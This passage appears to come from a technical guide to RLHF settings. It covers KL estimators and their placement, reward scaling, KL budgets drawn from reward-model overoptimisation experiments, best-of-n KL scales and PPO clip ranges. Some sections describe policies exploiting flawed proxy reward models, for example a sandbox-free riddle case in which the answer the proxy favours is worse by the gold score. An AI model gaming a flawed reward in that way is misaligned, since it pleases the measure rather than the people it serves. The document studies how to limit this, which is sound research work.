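A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 entries for GPT-2). If every string has one standard split, and both the policy and the reference generate only that split, then a string's probability equals the probability of its token sequence. The KL per response then depends only on the probabilities the two models assign to strings, so changing the tokenizer would not change the total if those probabilities stayed the same.

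The condition matters because a model can sometimes produce the same word from different token sequences. Suppose the policy and the reference each write a certain word half the time. The policy always writes it as one token, while the reference writes it as one token half of those times and as two tokens otherwise. The strings are equally likely under both models, so the KL over strings is zero, but the KL over token sequences is 0.5 × ln 2, or 0.35 nats. Models usually put little probability on unusual splits, so the KL over strings is a good approximation of the KL over token sequences.

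KL per token does depend on the tokenizer. If a passage takes 25 tokens under one tokenizer and 40 under another, a total of 6 nats is 0.24 per token under the first and 0.15 under the second. To convert a per-token figure, a team can run both tokenizers over the same sample of responses and multiply by the old token count divided by the new one, here 25/40. The sample should resemble the new task, because the ratio may differ between English prose, code and Chinese. To convert a limit on response length in tokens, the team multiplies by the inverse, here 40/25.

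The clip range is harder to convert because it applies to each token separately. Suppose a word with a positive advantage becomes 1.4 times as likely during an update. If the word is a single token, it has passed the upper limit of 1.2, and raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective. If it is two tokens that each become 1.18 times as likely, both are still within the limit, and the word could become 1.44 times as likely before both reached it.

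The increase may not divide evenly between the two halves of a word. The second half of a long word is often nearly certain given the first. If its probability is already 0.95, it can rise by a factor of at most 1.05, so the first half must rise by a factor of at least 1.33 and will be clipped. A finer tokenizer therefore loosens the clip range for some words and barely changes it for others, so no single value of epsilon reproduces the old behaviour. Methods that clip one ratio for the whole response avoid part of this problem.

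The reproduction by Huang and colleagues is only indirect evidence on whether settings still work with a different tokenizer, because they also changed the model family and the learning rate. A direct test would train otherwise similar models with different tokenizers on the same text, then compare a fixed KL per response with a fixed KL per token.

### The scale of the reward

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant $c$ has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the KL coefficient by $c$:

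$$\mathbb{E}[c\,r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL} = c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\lambda}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

Doubling all rewards at a KL coefficient of 0.05 gives the same optimal policy as keeping the rewards and lowering the coefficient to 0.025. This is because 2r − 0.05 KL = 2(r − 0.025 KL), and the factor of 2 outside the brackets scales the objective without changing which policy maximises it.

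As a first approximation, the KL coefficient scales in proportion to the standard deviation of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03 for Reddit summaries, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1. For a reward model whose scores have a standard deviation of 4, the equivalent coefficient is 0.12. Keeping 0.03 would make the penalty a quarter as strong relative to the reward.

This spread is best measured among several responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all rewards for one prompt doesn't change the best policy, but differences in average reward between prompts inflate the overall standard deviation. If scores average 0 on one prompt and 6 on another, with a standard deviation of 1 within each, the overall standard deviation is about 3.2. Using that figure in the conversion would make the penalty three times too strong.

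The equivalence applies only to the best policy, and training can still differ. Larger rewards produce larger gradients and larger targets for PPO's value network, which predicts the reward, so the learning rate may need retuning. Clipping extreme rewards breaks the equivalence because the rewards are then no longer all multiplied by the same constant.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, show what happens when two rewards differ by more than a constant factor. They replaced the ordinary reward $r$ with

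$$u(x,y) = \ln \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

where $r^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the score of a response that is already good enough. For helpfulness they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the supervised model's scores on the same prompt, and for harmlessness the score of a stock refusal. Two points below this reference score, an extra point of reward is still worth about 0.88 points after the transformation. Two points above, it is worth only 0.12, so a fixed KL coefficient becomes effectively seven times as strong between those two levels.

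Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on dialogue data from Anthropic. To compare policies that had drifted equally far, they had to search for coefficients separately for each reward, using a rule of thumb to predict the final drift. For helpfulness, their coefficients ranged from 0.088 to 0.29 with the ordinary reward and from 0.020 to 0.14 with the transformed one. The lower ends differ by a factor of 4.3 and the upper ends by 2.0. For harmlessness, the factors were 6.2 and 1.6.

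No single multiplier would have converted one set of coefficients into the other. Even with the ordinary reward, the same model and algorithm needed coefficients of 0.20 to 0.47 for harmlessness, well above most of the helpfulness range. Matching standard deviations therefore gives a starting point for a search. Wang and colleagues also found that the transformed reward gave better win rates at every level of KL, so two runs with equal KL may still differ in quality.

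### Three estimators of the same divergence

Software computes KL from sampled tokens, and a dashboard figure depends on the formula it uses. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, popularised alternatives to the plain log-ratio. For a sampled token with log-ratio $\delta = \ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the three common estimators are

$$k_1 = \delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-\delta} - 1 + \delta$$

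According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), InstructGPT used the KL estimator $k_1$ and DeepSeekMath used $k_3$. Both equal the true KL divergence on average. The average of $k_2$ generally differs from it, but is close when the policy and reference are similar.

Interest in alternatives to $k_1$ comes from its noise, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*. In the yes-or-no example, suppose the policy has moved the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.55. The true KL is 0.005 nats, but single values of $k_1$ have a standard deviation of 0.1, twenty times as large. For $k_3$ the standard deviation is 0.0007.

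This advantage shrinks as the policy drifts. When the probability of "yes" is 0.9, the true KL is 0.368 nats and both estimators have a standard deviation of about 0.67. The average of $k_2$ is 0.285, so switching a run's logging from $k_1$ to $k_2$ would lower the reported KL by almost a quarter even if the policy had not changed.

All of this assumes that the policy generated the tokens. PyTorch's documentation page for its $k_3$ function, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, warns that on tokens from any other source the result is still non-negative but does not estimate the KL in either direction. A $k_3$ value computed on stored human answers therefore can't be compared with a KL budget.

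### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

An estimator of the KL divergence can have the right average and still train the policy in the wrong direction. The policy affects the divergence through both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response occurs. When software differentiates a sampled estimate as part of the loss, it treats the samples as fixed, so the gradient omits the change in how often responses occur. Subtracting the estimate from the reward instead treats it as a fixed number, which leaves out the change in the log-ratios.

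Placing $k_1$ in the reward leaves out a part of the gradient that averages zero, so the gradient is still correct. Placing $k_1$ in the loss gives only that part, so the average gradient is zero and the penalty only adds noise, whatever its coefficient. Tang and Munos show that $k_2$ in the loss gives the correct gradient for a single token, even though its value is biased. Placing $k_3$ in the loss gives the gradient of the KL with its arguments swapped, so that the reference comes first.

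The numbers below are for the yes-or-no example. They are average gradients of the penalty with respect to the logit of "yes", before multiplication by the KL coefficient. A positive number means the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference. The last column gives the results Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues reported in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) from training language models with four of these arrangements.

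| Estimator and placement | "Yes" moved from 0.5 to 0.9 | "Yes" moved from 0.01 to 0.5 | Training in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in reward (correct) | 0.20 | 1.15 | Stable, best scores |
| $k_1$ in loss | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| $k_2$ in loss (correct) | 0.20 | 1.15 | Not tested |
| $k_3$ in loss | 0.40 | 0.49 | Stable, lower scores |
| $k_3$ in reward | −0.20 | 0.66 | Partial or complete collapse |

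With $k_3$ in the loss, the penalty is twice as strong as intended in one case and less than half as strong in the other. The weak case is more worrying because it occurs when a response that was rare under the reference has become common, which is how a policy exploits a faulty reward model. With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty can push the policy further from the reference, which may help explain the collapses.

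Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They compared $k_1$ in the reward with $k_3$ in the loss, which is the usual arrangement in GRPO. At a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen scored 6 per cent higher on mathematics and 19 per cent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology with $k_1$ in the reward than with $k_3$ in the loss. Llama gained more on mathematics (16 per cent) than on the sciences (4 per cent).

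Tang and Munos found much less difference between $k_3$ in the loss and a correct gradient. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the two methods gave similar reward for a given KL. They suggest that the direction of the KL hardly matters while the policy stays close to the reference. In the toy example, when the probability of "yes" moves from 0.5 to 0.55, the correct gradient is 0.0497 and the gradient from $k_3$ in the loss is 0.05.

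The two results are compatible. Shah and colleagues used the same coefficient for both arrangements in their main comparison, but the same coefficient penalises drift differently in each. Some of their gain may therefore come from a difference in effective penalty strength that retuning could remove.

Retuning is less likely to help when the policy is far from the reference. Tang and Munos also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them. A correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while using $k_3$ in the loss reduced it only slightly. Gradients that also accounted for how each token affects drift later in the response reduced it further. A per-token penalty in the loss omits that later effect, even with $k_2$.

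Verma's guide advises putting the penalty in the reward until libraries correct the $k_3$ loss. It describes the gain on unfamiliar tasks as large, which fits Shah and colleagues' results for Qwen but not for Llama. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) favours $k_2$ in the loss for models that don't generate text strictly from left to right. The paper applies the estimators to whole responses, where the exponential in $k_3$ can produce very large values. For example, a response with a log-ratio of −6 gives a $k_3$ of 396 and a $k_2$ of 18.

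None of the four arrangements that Shah and colleagues tested gives a correct gradient when older versions of the policy wrote the responses, as happens in large asynchronous runs. Even so, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss kept training stable in such runs with a coefficient of 0.005, while training without a penalty was unstable.

Changing algorithms can move the KL penalty between the reward and the loss, even if the coefficient stays the same. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) still describes PPO-based RLHF as subtracting the log-ratio from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO normally puts $k_3$ in the loss. Standard GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses to a prompt, which rescales the reward but not a penalty in the loss.

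Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy writes 16 answers per prompt. If 8 are correct, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, and dividing them by it makes a penalty coefficient of 0.01 act like 0.005 on the original rewards. If only 1 is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the same coefficient acts like 0.0024, so the penalty is about half as strong on the harder prompt. Subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalising avoids this, because the division then applies to both.

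## How large a KL budget the evidence supports

Most of the evidence on how many nats of KL to allow comes from experiments with two reward models. The policy is trained against one, called the proxy, and a better one, called the gold reward model, scores the results. As the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grows, the proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises, levels off and often falls. Researchers call that fall overoptimisation, and a KL budget is supposed to stop training before the fall begins.

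### Reward and the square root of KL

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained dialogue assistants at Anthropic in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For much of each run, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes four times the divergence, so if the first 6 nats raise the reward by one point, a second point takes another 18 nats.

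Their explanation starts from a small change of size $\delta$ in the policy. Nobody had optimised the initial policy for this reward, so a small change in the right direction raises the reward in proportion to $\delta$. The KL divergence is zero when the policy hasn't changed and positive for a change in any direction, so it grows in proportion to $\delta^2$. In the yes-or-no example, moving the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.55 gives a KL of 0.005 nats. Moving it to 0.6 instead doubles the reward gain and quadruples the KL to 0.02 nats.

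This argument applies only to small changes in the policy, and Anthropic's runs reached a KL divergence of up to about 100 nats. Bai and colleagues inferred from the long straight stretch in their plots that most of RLHF training stays in the small-change regime. Their KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, was probably too weak to shape the curves.

The square-root relation describes the score the policy is trained on, which is the wrong score for setting a budget. To check that score, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised policies against one model and scored them with both. The two scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the second model's score fell below the first's. The scores agreed better when the reward models were larger. The test probably misses some faults, because two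 reward models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

### Where the gold reward peaks

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the turning point systematically. They used the InstructGPT set-up but replaced the human labellers with that project's 6-billion-parameter reward model. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

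Gao and colleagues optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model's weights alone: the model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the proxy picks its favourite. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

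The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. (They are alpha and beta in the paper, but beta already has other meanings here.) Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold reward rises, and $b$ sets how soon the proxy's faults offset that rise.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, which for best-of-n is at $d = a/2b$, with a gold reward of $a^2/4b$. (One caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the exponential makes it very sensitive to the constants. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at 20 nats. Lowering $b$ by 10%, to 0.36, moves the peak to 35 nats. A small error in fitting $b$ would therefore make a KL budget badly wrong.

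In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could hold $a$ constant across proxy sizes, and $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Larger proxies therefore allow more drift before the gold reward declines. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert also reads the published curves as showing that the gold reward peaks later and falls more gently with larger proxies. A drift that is harmless with a 3-billion-parameter proxy may be well past the peak with a 3-million-parameter one, so the experiment does not give a single KL budget in nats that suits every proxy.

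The formulas give the share of the gold gain lost by missing the peak, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. The table shows the gold gain at various amounts of drift, as a share of the gain at the peak.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
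| 7.4 times | Worse than the starting policy | 0% |

In reinforcement learning, a KL budget that is half or double the ideal loses less than a tenth of the gain. A budget a quarter of the ideal loses 15 per cent and one four times the ideal loses 39 per cent, so a team that is unsure should choose the lower figure. These are averages over many prompts, and they can hide rare but very bad answers.

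Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fit. They tested the best-of-n formula more rigorously, choosing its form from data up to 6 nats and then predicting results up to 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is certainly wrong for very small drifts, because its slope is infinite at zero.

The paper also explains why the gold reward falls rather than levelling off. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent random noise, choosing answers by the proxy would partly select for noise. If the gold score and the noise were also normally distributed with equal variance, half of every proxy gain would be real, and the gold reward would keep rising. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy's errors must grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a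 proxy that learned this would keep rewarding length after it stopped helping.

The paper shows the gold score falling on a single prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

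### Larger policies

A KL budget chosen for a small policy may also suit a larger one. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, then repeated the test with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but both policies' gold rewards peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost identical. Bai and colleagues found similar evidence. When every policy trained against the same reward model, the curves for different policy sizes were roughly parallel, though the smallest policies were unstable.

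Results from two policy sizes are weak evidence for a rule. Gao, posting as leogao in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, called the evidence on policy size "very preliminary", and the paper lists policy size among the points that need more work.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write stories. They used online DPO, in which a 4-billion-parameter judge chose between fresh pairs of stories from the current policy. A 32-billion-parameter judge provided the gold scores. When the smaller judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold score at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320. The two smallest policies peaked at around step 460, near the end of the recorded run. When the smaller judge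 answered directly, larger policies did better.

These peaks are measured in training steps, so they don't directly contradict a result about KL divergence. If the largest policy drifted fastest, it could have reached the same KL in fewer steps. But in Gao and colleagues' runs, the larger policy drifted more slowly. If that was also true of the Qwen policies, the largest one peaked at a much lower KL than the others, and the older finding fails for this kind of judge. The KL records can't show whether this happened, because earlier processing had smoothed some of them. Raychev and colleagues decline to derive a safe threshold from these records.

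Current evidence gives some support for reusing a KL budget across policy sizes when the reward model stays the same. It gives less support for reusing a step limit, and a team moving to a larger policy should check the gold score earlier in the run than it did before.

### Adding a penalty or stopping early

Gao and colleagues also trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with a range of KL coefficients. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with and without a penalty. A stronger penalty only made the run settle at a lower KL, and stopping an unpenalised run at that KL would have given the same gold reward.

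At a given KL, penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no more gold reward, so a team watching only the proxy would wrongly conclude that the penalty had improved the policy. In the forum discussion, leogao guessed that penalised runs take many more steps to reach the same KL, and that the extra steps "do something weird".

According to leogao, the researchers replicated the equivalence between a KL penalty and early stopping in other environments but not with some other hyperparameters, and they trusted it less than the paper's other findings.

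Later experiments seem at first to contradict it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with open models: a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers. With a single proxy, PPO overoptimised over 3,000 steps unless the KL coefficient was as high as 0.2, and that setting reduced performance considerably. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) likewise reports that PPO on an ordinary reward model did much better with KL regularisation than without.

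But these experiments compare policies at the end of training, when the unpenalised ones have drifted further, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies that had drifted equally far. Both results can be true, because a penalty protects a run that nobody stops in time, and stopping in time may protect it equally well.

Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in Gao and colleagues' runs. At that rate, a run that reaches 5 nats after 1,000 steps would reach about 20 after 2,000. A team that drops the penalty therefore needs a stopping rule and has to check KL often. There is little reason to expect a higher penalty coefficient to produce a better policy at the same KL.

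### Best-of-n as a ruler

A figure such as 6 nats means little on its own. Best-of-n sampling gives it a scale, because the standard formula for its KL divergence from the original model depends only on $n$:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

We can derive the KL divergence for best-of-$n$ sampling by giving each answer a percentile rank $u$ by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Answers from the original model are spread evenly over this range, so their density is 1. The best of $n$ answers has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this second density over best-of-$n$ answers, which is $\ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]$. The average of $\ln u$ is $-1/n$, so the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

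A second scale comes from OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*. If the model keeps sampling until an answer falls in a chosen set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's original probability. Accepting only the top 1 per cent of answers therefore gives a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The table shows both scales.

| Best of | KL divergence | Same KL as accepting only the top |
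|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 nats | 1 in 2 |
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 1 in 6 |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 1 in 37 |
| 1,100 | 6.0 nats | 1 in 400 |
| 8,192 | 8.0 nats | 1 in 3,000 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 1 in 22,000 |

By this measure the old default of 6 nats is generous, since it allows as much selection as picking the best of 1,100 answers. The 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for sentiment correspond to picking the best of 60,000.

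PPO uses KL much less efficiently than best-of-n. Lambert puts the difference in Gao and colleagues' curves at about tenfold. Best-of-n only chooses among answers the original model gives, while each PPO update builds on the last and can change the model in ways unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. A PPO run at 6 nats has probably exploited its reward model far less than best-of-1,100 would, so a KL budget taken from a best-of-n curve will usually be too tight for PPO.

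The formula also overstates the KL in some cases. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound, although many papers had used it as an exact value. The derivation assumes that no answer comes up twice. In the yes-or-no example, the true KL for best-of-10 is 0.685 nats, just under the maximum of 0.69, but the formula gives 1.40.

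Beirami and colleagues show that the error in the best-of-$n$ KL formula is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability of the most likely answer. At $n$ = 1,100, if that probability is one in a billion, the error is at most about 0.002 nats. Long, open-ended answers are usually at least that rare, so the formula works for them. For classification or one-line factual questions, it can be badly wrong, and a peak plotted at 6 nats may have occurred at 2.

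### How the budget grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues varied both the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but four passes over the same comparisons gave no more gold reward than one. The researchers found no clean formula linking the amount of data to $a$ and $b$.

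Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large pool of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool relevant. The policy knows the results of $M$ comparisons between answers in the pool, made before anyone knew which prompt would come up, and may drift at most $K$ nats from a policy that ignores reward. Its average gain in gold reward then satisfies

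$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Up to constants, the gain is of the order of $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$. The proof sets two separate ceilings, and the lower one applies.

The ceiling from drift uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity $f$ under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old policy. Take $f$ to be $t$ times the reward above average, for some positive number $t$. For normally distributed rewards, the inequality becomes

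$$t \cdot \text{gain} \;\le\; K + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sigma^2$$

Dividing by $t$ and setting $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which minimizes the right side, gives a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This is the same square-root relation, but here it is an upper bound on the gain in gold reward, and it holds for large changes too. At 6 nats the bound is 3.5 standard deviations. Best-of-n comes close to it, since the best of 1,100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean.

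The ceiling from data follows from counting the answers compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and give the policy no information about any others. On average, at most $2pM$ of these answers are relevant to the prompt. Even with perfect information about those, the policy could do no better than pick the best one. If their quality scores are normal draws, the expected maximum grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

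Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get within a constant factor of a similar limit. They compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which gives a full ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked answer from a random group of about $e^K$ relevant ones. The guaranteed gain depends on $\ln(p\sqrt{2M})$, which grows half as fast with $M$ as the logarithm in the upper bound.

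The practical rule is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Drift beyond that budget can't raise gold reward further because the data doesn't contain the necessary information. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises the data ceiling by ln 500, or 6.2 nats. On the more cautious lower bound, the increase is 3.1 nats. Doubling the data adds at most 0.7 nats.

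The theory predicts how a budget should grow but not where it should start, because that depends on $p$, which nobody knows for a real dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, the data ceiling is 13.3 nats if every answer is relevant to every prompt, and 6.4 nats if one in a thousand is. The bound also doesn't account for overoptimisation. Past the ceiling, the best achievable gain stays flat, and any fall has to come from a flawed proxy, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

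To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter chat model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. The gold model judged 300 pairs of these answers per prompt. The researchers trained each size of proxy on ten amounts of data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000. They then used each proxy to select among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached at any $n$.

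The peak reward rose almost linearly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. A straight line explained between 97 and 99 per cent of the variation across the ten amounts of data without label noise, and about 95 to 96 per cent with about a third of the labels flipped. Growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ fitted far worse, explaining about 80 and 57 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy without noise. The results were nearly the same when the researchers reweighted the 8,192 answers to imitate the ideal policy under a KL penalty.

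This is good evidence that extra comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns, and weaker evidence for the exact formula. Plain $\ln M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well as $\sqrt{\ln M}$ (99.0 per cent against 99.2), and slightly better with noisy labels. The two are hard to tell apart because $\sqrt{\ln M}$ rises by only 40 per cent over the whole range. For the larger proxies without noise, statistical tests favoured the square root. The fitted line also has a free starting level, which the bound lacks.

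The budget rule has less support than the reward curve. The experiment fitted the height of the peak but not the KL at which it occurs, so the extra 6 nats come from the theory. The search also stopped at best-of-8,192, or 8 nats, so it could not have found a peak beyond that. Larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, so some of the benefit of more data may come from prompt variety. A team that collects many more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

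The preferences were also simulated. Real labellers disagree, get tired and reward answers that only look good, and a gold model does not reliably reproduce any of this. The experiment selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, so the 6 nats are on the efficient best-of-n scale, and the equivalent for PPO is unknown. Aouad and colleagues name human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

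### One budget for each reward model

Changing the reward model can move the right setting much further than this. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and gave each answer either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With either method, a KL coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimisation with no notable loss of performance. With the same policy, prompts and gold model, a single proxy needed 0.2, so a team that copied the 0.01 without the ensemble would have set the coefficient twenty times too low.

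*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* describes a reward model trained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers. With this reward model, PPO needed no KL regularisation. Some good policies were so far from the reference policy that a conventional KL budget would have excluded them.

A poor reward model supports a smaller KL budget. Huang and colleagues' two failed summarisation runs, which used their weakest reward model, ended below 100 nats, a range that Bai and colleagues considered typical for their dialogue models. The two projects' answers also differed in length, but no single budget in nats could have suited both.

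Fresh data can also renew a KL budget. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new human comparisons. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that splitting a run into $k$ equal rounds would add $b\,d \ln k$ to the final gold reward, assuming that each new reward model has the same constants and that the distances $d$ add up over the rounds. If a single-round run would have stopped at its peak, splitting it into two rounds would raise the gain by 69 per cent at the same total distance. They did not test this prediction, and it must fail once the rounds become very short.

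A team that inherits a budget of 6 nats therefore also needs to know which reward model it was used with, how many comparisons of what kind trained that model, and which optimiser was used. If all of these stay the same, the evidence gives the team some reason to keep the budget for a larger policy. If the team has ten times as many comparisons, the theory allows one or two more nats on the best-of-n scale. A new reward model requires a new measurement, using a short run scored by people or a stronger model at several levels of drift from the initial policy. These experiments did not cover verifiable rewards or DPO-type losses, which have their own overoptimisation curves.

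## Clip ranges and clip fractions

The usual clip range of 0.2 comes from experiments on simulated robots. Schulman and colleagues compared several ways of restraining policy updates on seven physics tasks, such as making a cheetah-like figure run. They chose these tasks because training on them took little compute. The policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units, so it had only a few thousand weights. They trained each setting for one million time steps per task, with three random seeds. The table gives average scores over the 21 runs, scaled so that on each task a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

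| Limit on each update | Setting and average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clip range | 0.1: 0.76; **0.2: 0.82**; 0.3: 0.70 |
| Adaptive penalty with a KL target | 0.003: 0.68; **0.01: 0.74**; 0.03: 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty weight | 0.3: 0.62; 1: 0.71; **3: 0.72**; 10: 0.69 |

These results are good evidence for having some limit, although the negative score without one comes mainly from the cheetah task. The evidence for 0.2 in particular is weak because Schulman and colleagues tested only three clip ranges and didn't report the spread between runs, so the 0.06 difference in score between 0.1 and 0.2 could be partly luck. For Atari games, they started the clip range at 0.1 and shrank it steadily to zero over training.

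Language-model training differs from the robot tasks in ways that matter for clipping. The robots' actions were continuous, so the policy had no vocabulary and no rare tokens. Schulman and colleagues took 320 gradient steps on each batch of 2,048 time steps (ten passes in minibatches of 64) before collecting new data, at a learning rate of 0.0003. In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with four minibatches per batch and a learning rate of 0.000001.

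A clip range of 0.2 spread from general reinforcement learning libraries to language-model code. OpenAI's teaching code, Stable-Baselines3 and Hugging Face's TRL all adopted it as a default for PPO. Their choice of default is not further evidence that 0.2 suits language models.

### The per-update KL target of 0.01

The per-update KL target has the same origin. A target of 0.01 scored best of the three that Schulman and colleagues tried, but below clipping at 0.1 or 0.2. OpenAI's teaching code uses such a target together with clipping, a combination that the 2017 experiment did not include.

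For small changes, the KL divergence between the new and old policies is about half the average squared log-ratio of their action probabilities. If every action's ratio were at a clip limit of 0.2, the divergence would be about 0.02 nats. Schulman and colleagues found that the clipped objective peaked at a divergence of about 0.02 nats on the first policy update for a one-legged hopping robot.

The probabilities of most tokens barely change in one update, so the mean divergence is usually small. Suppose 0.3 per cent of tokens have a log-ratio of 0.3 and the rest have 0.01. The mean divergence is then about 0.0002 nats per token. A stopping threshold of 0.01 is about fifty times higher, so it would not stop the update. Before relying on an inherited threshold, a team should log the divergence for a few rounds to see whether it ever comes close.

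### What moves the clip fraction

Little evidence supports the advice on what clip fraction is healthy. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, from a course on RLHF, includes a debugging checklist in which 0 per cent means that clipping never activates and more than 50 per cent means that the policy is changing too fast. Lambert cites no experiment for either figure and gives no healthy range between them. Both figures are useful for spotting a broken run, but they don't justify tuning a working run towards a specific value such as 20 per cent.

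In *Part I*, a comparison of popular reinforcement learning tricks, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a clip fraction of only about 0.003 when training base models (models that have had only pre-training) on mathematics. A value this low is compatible with normal training, and the clip fraction depends heavily on settings other than the clip range.

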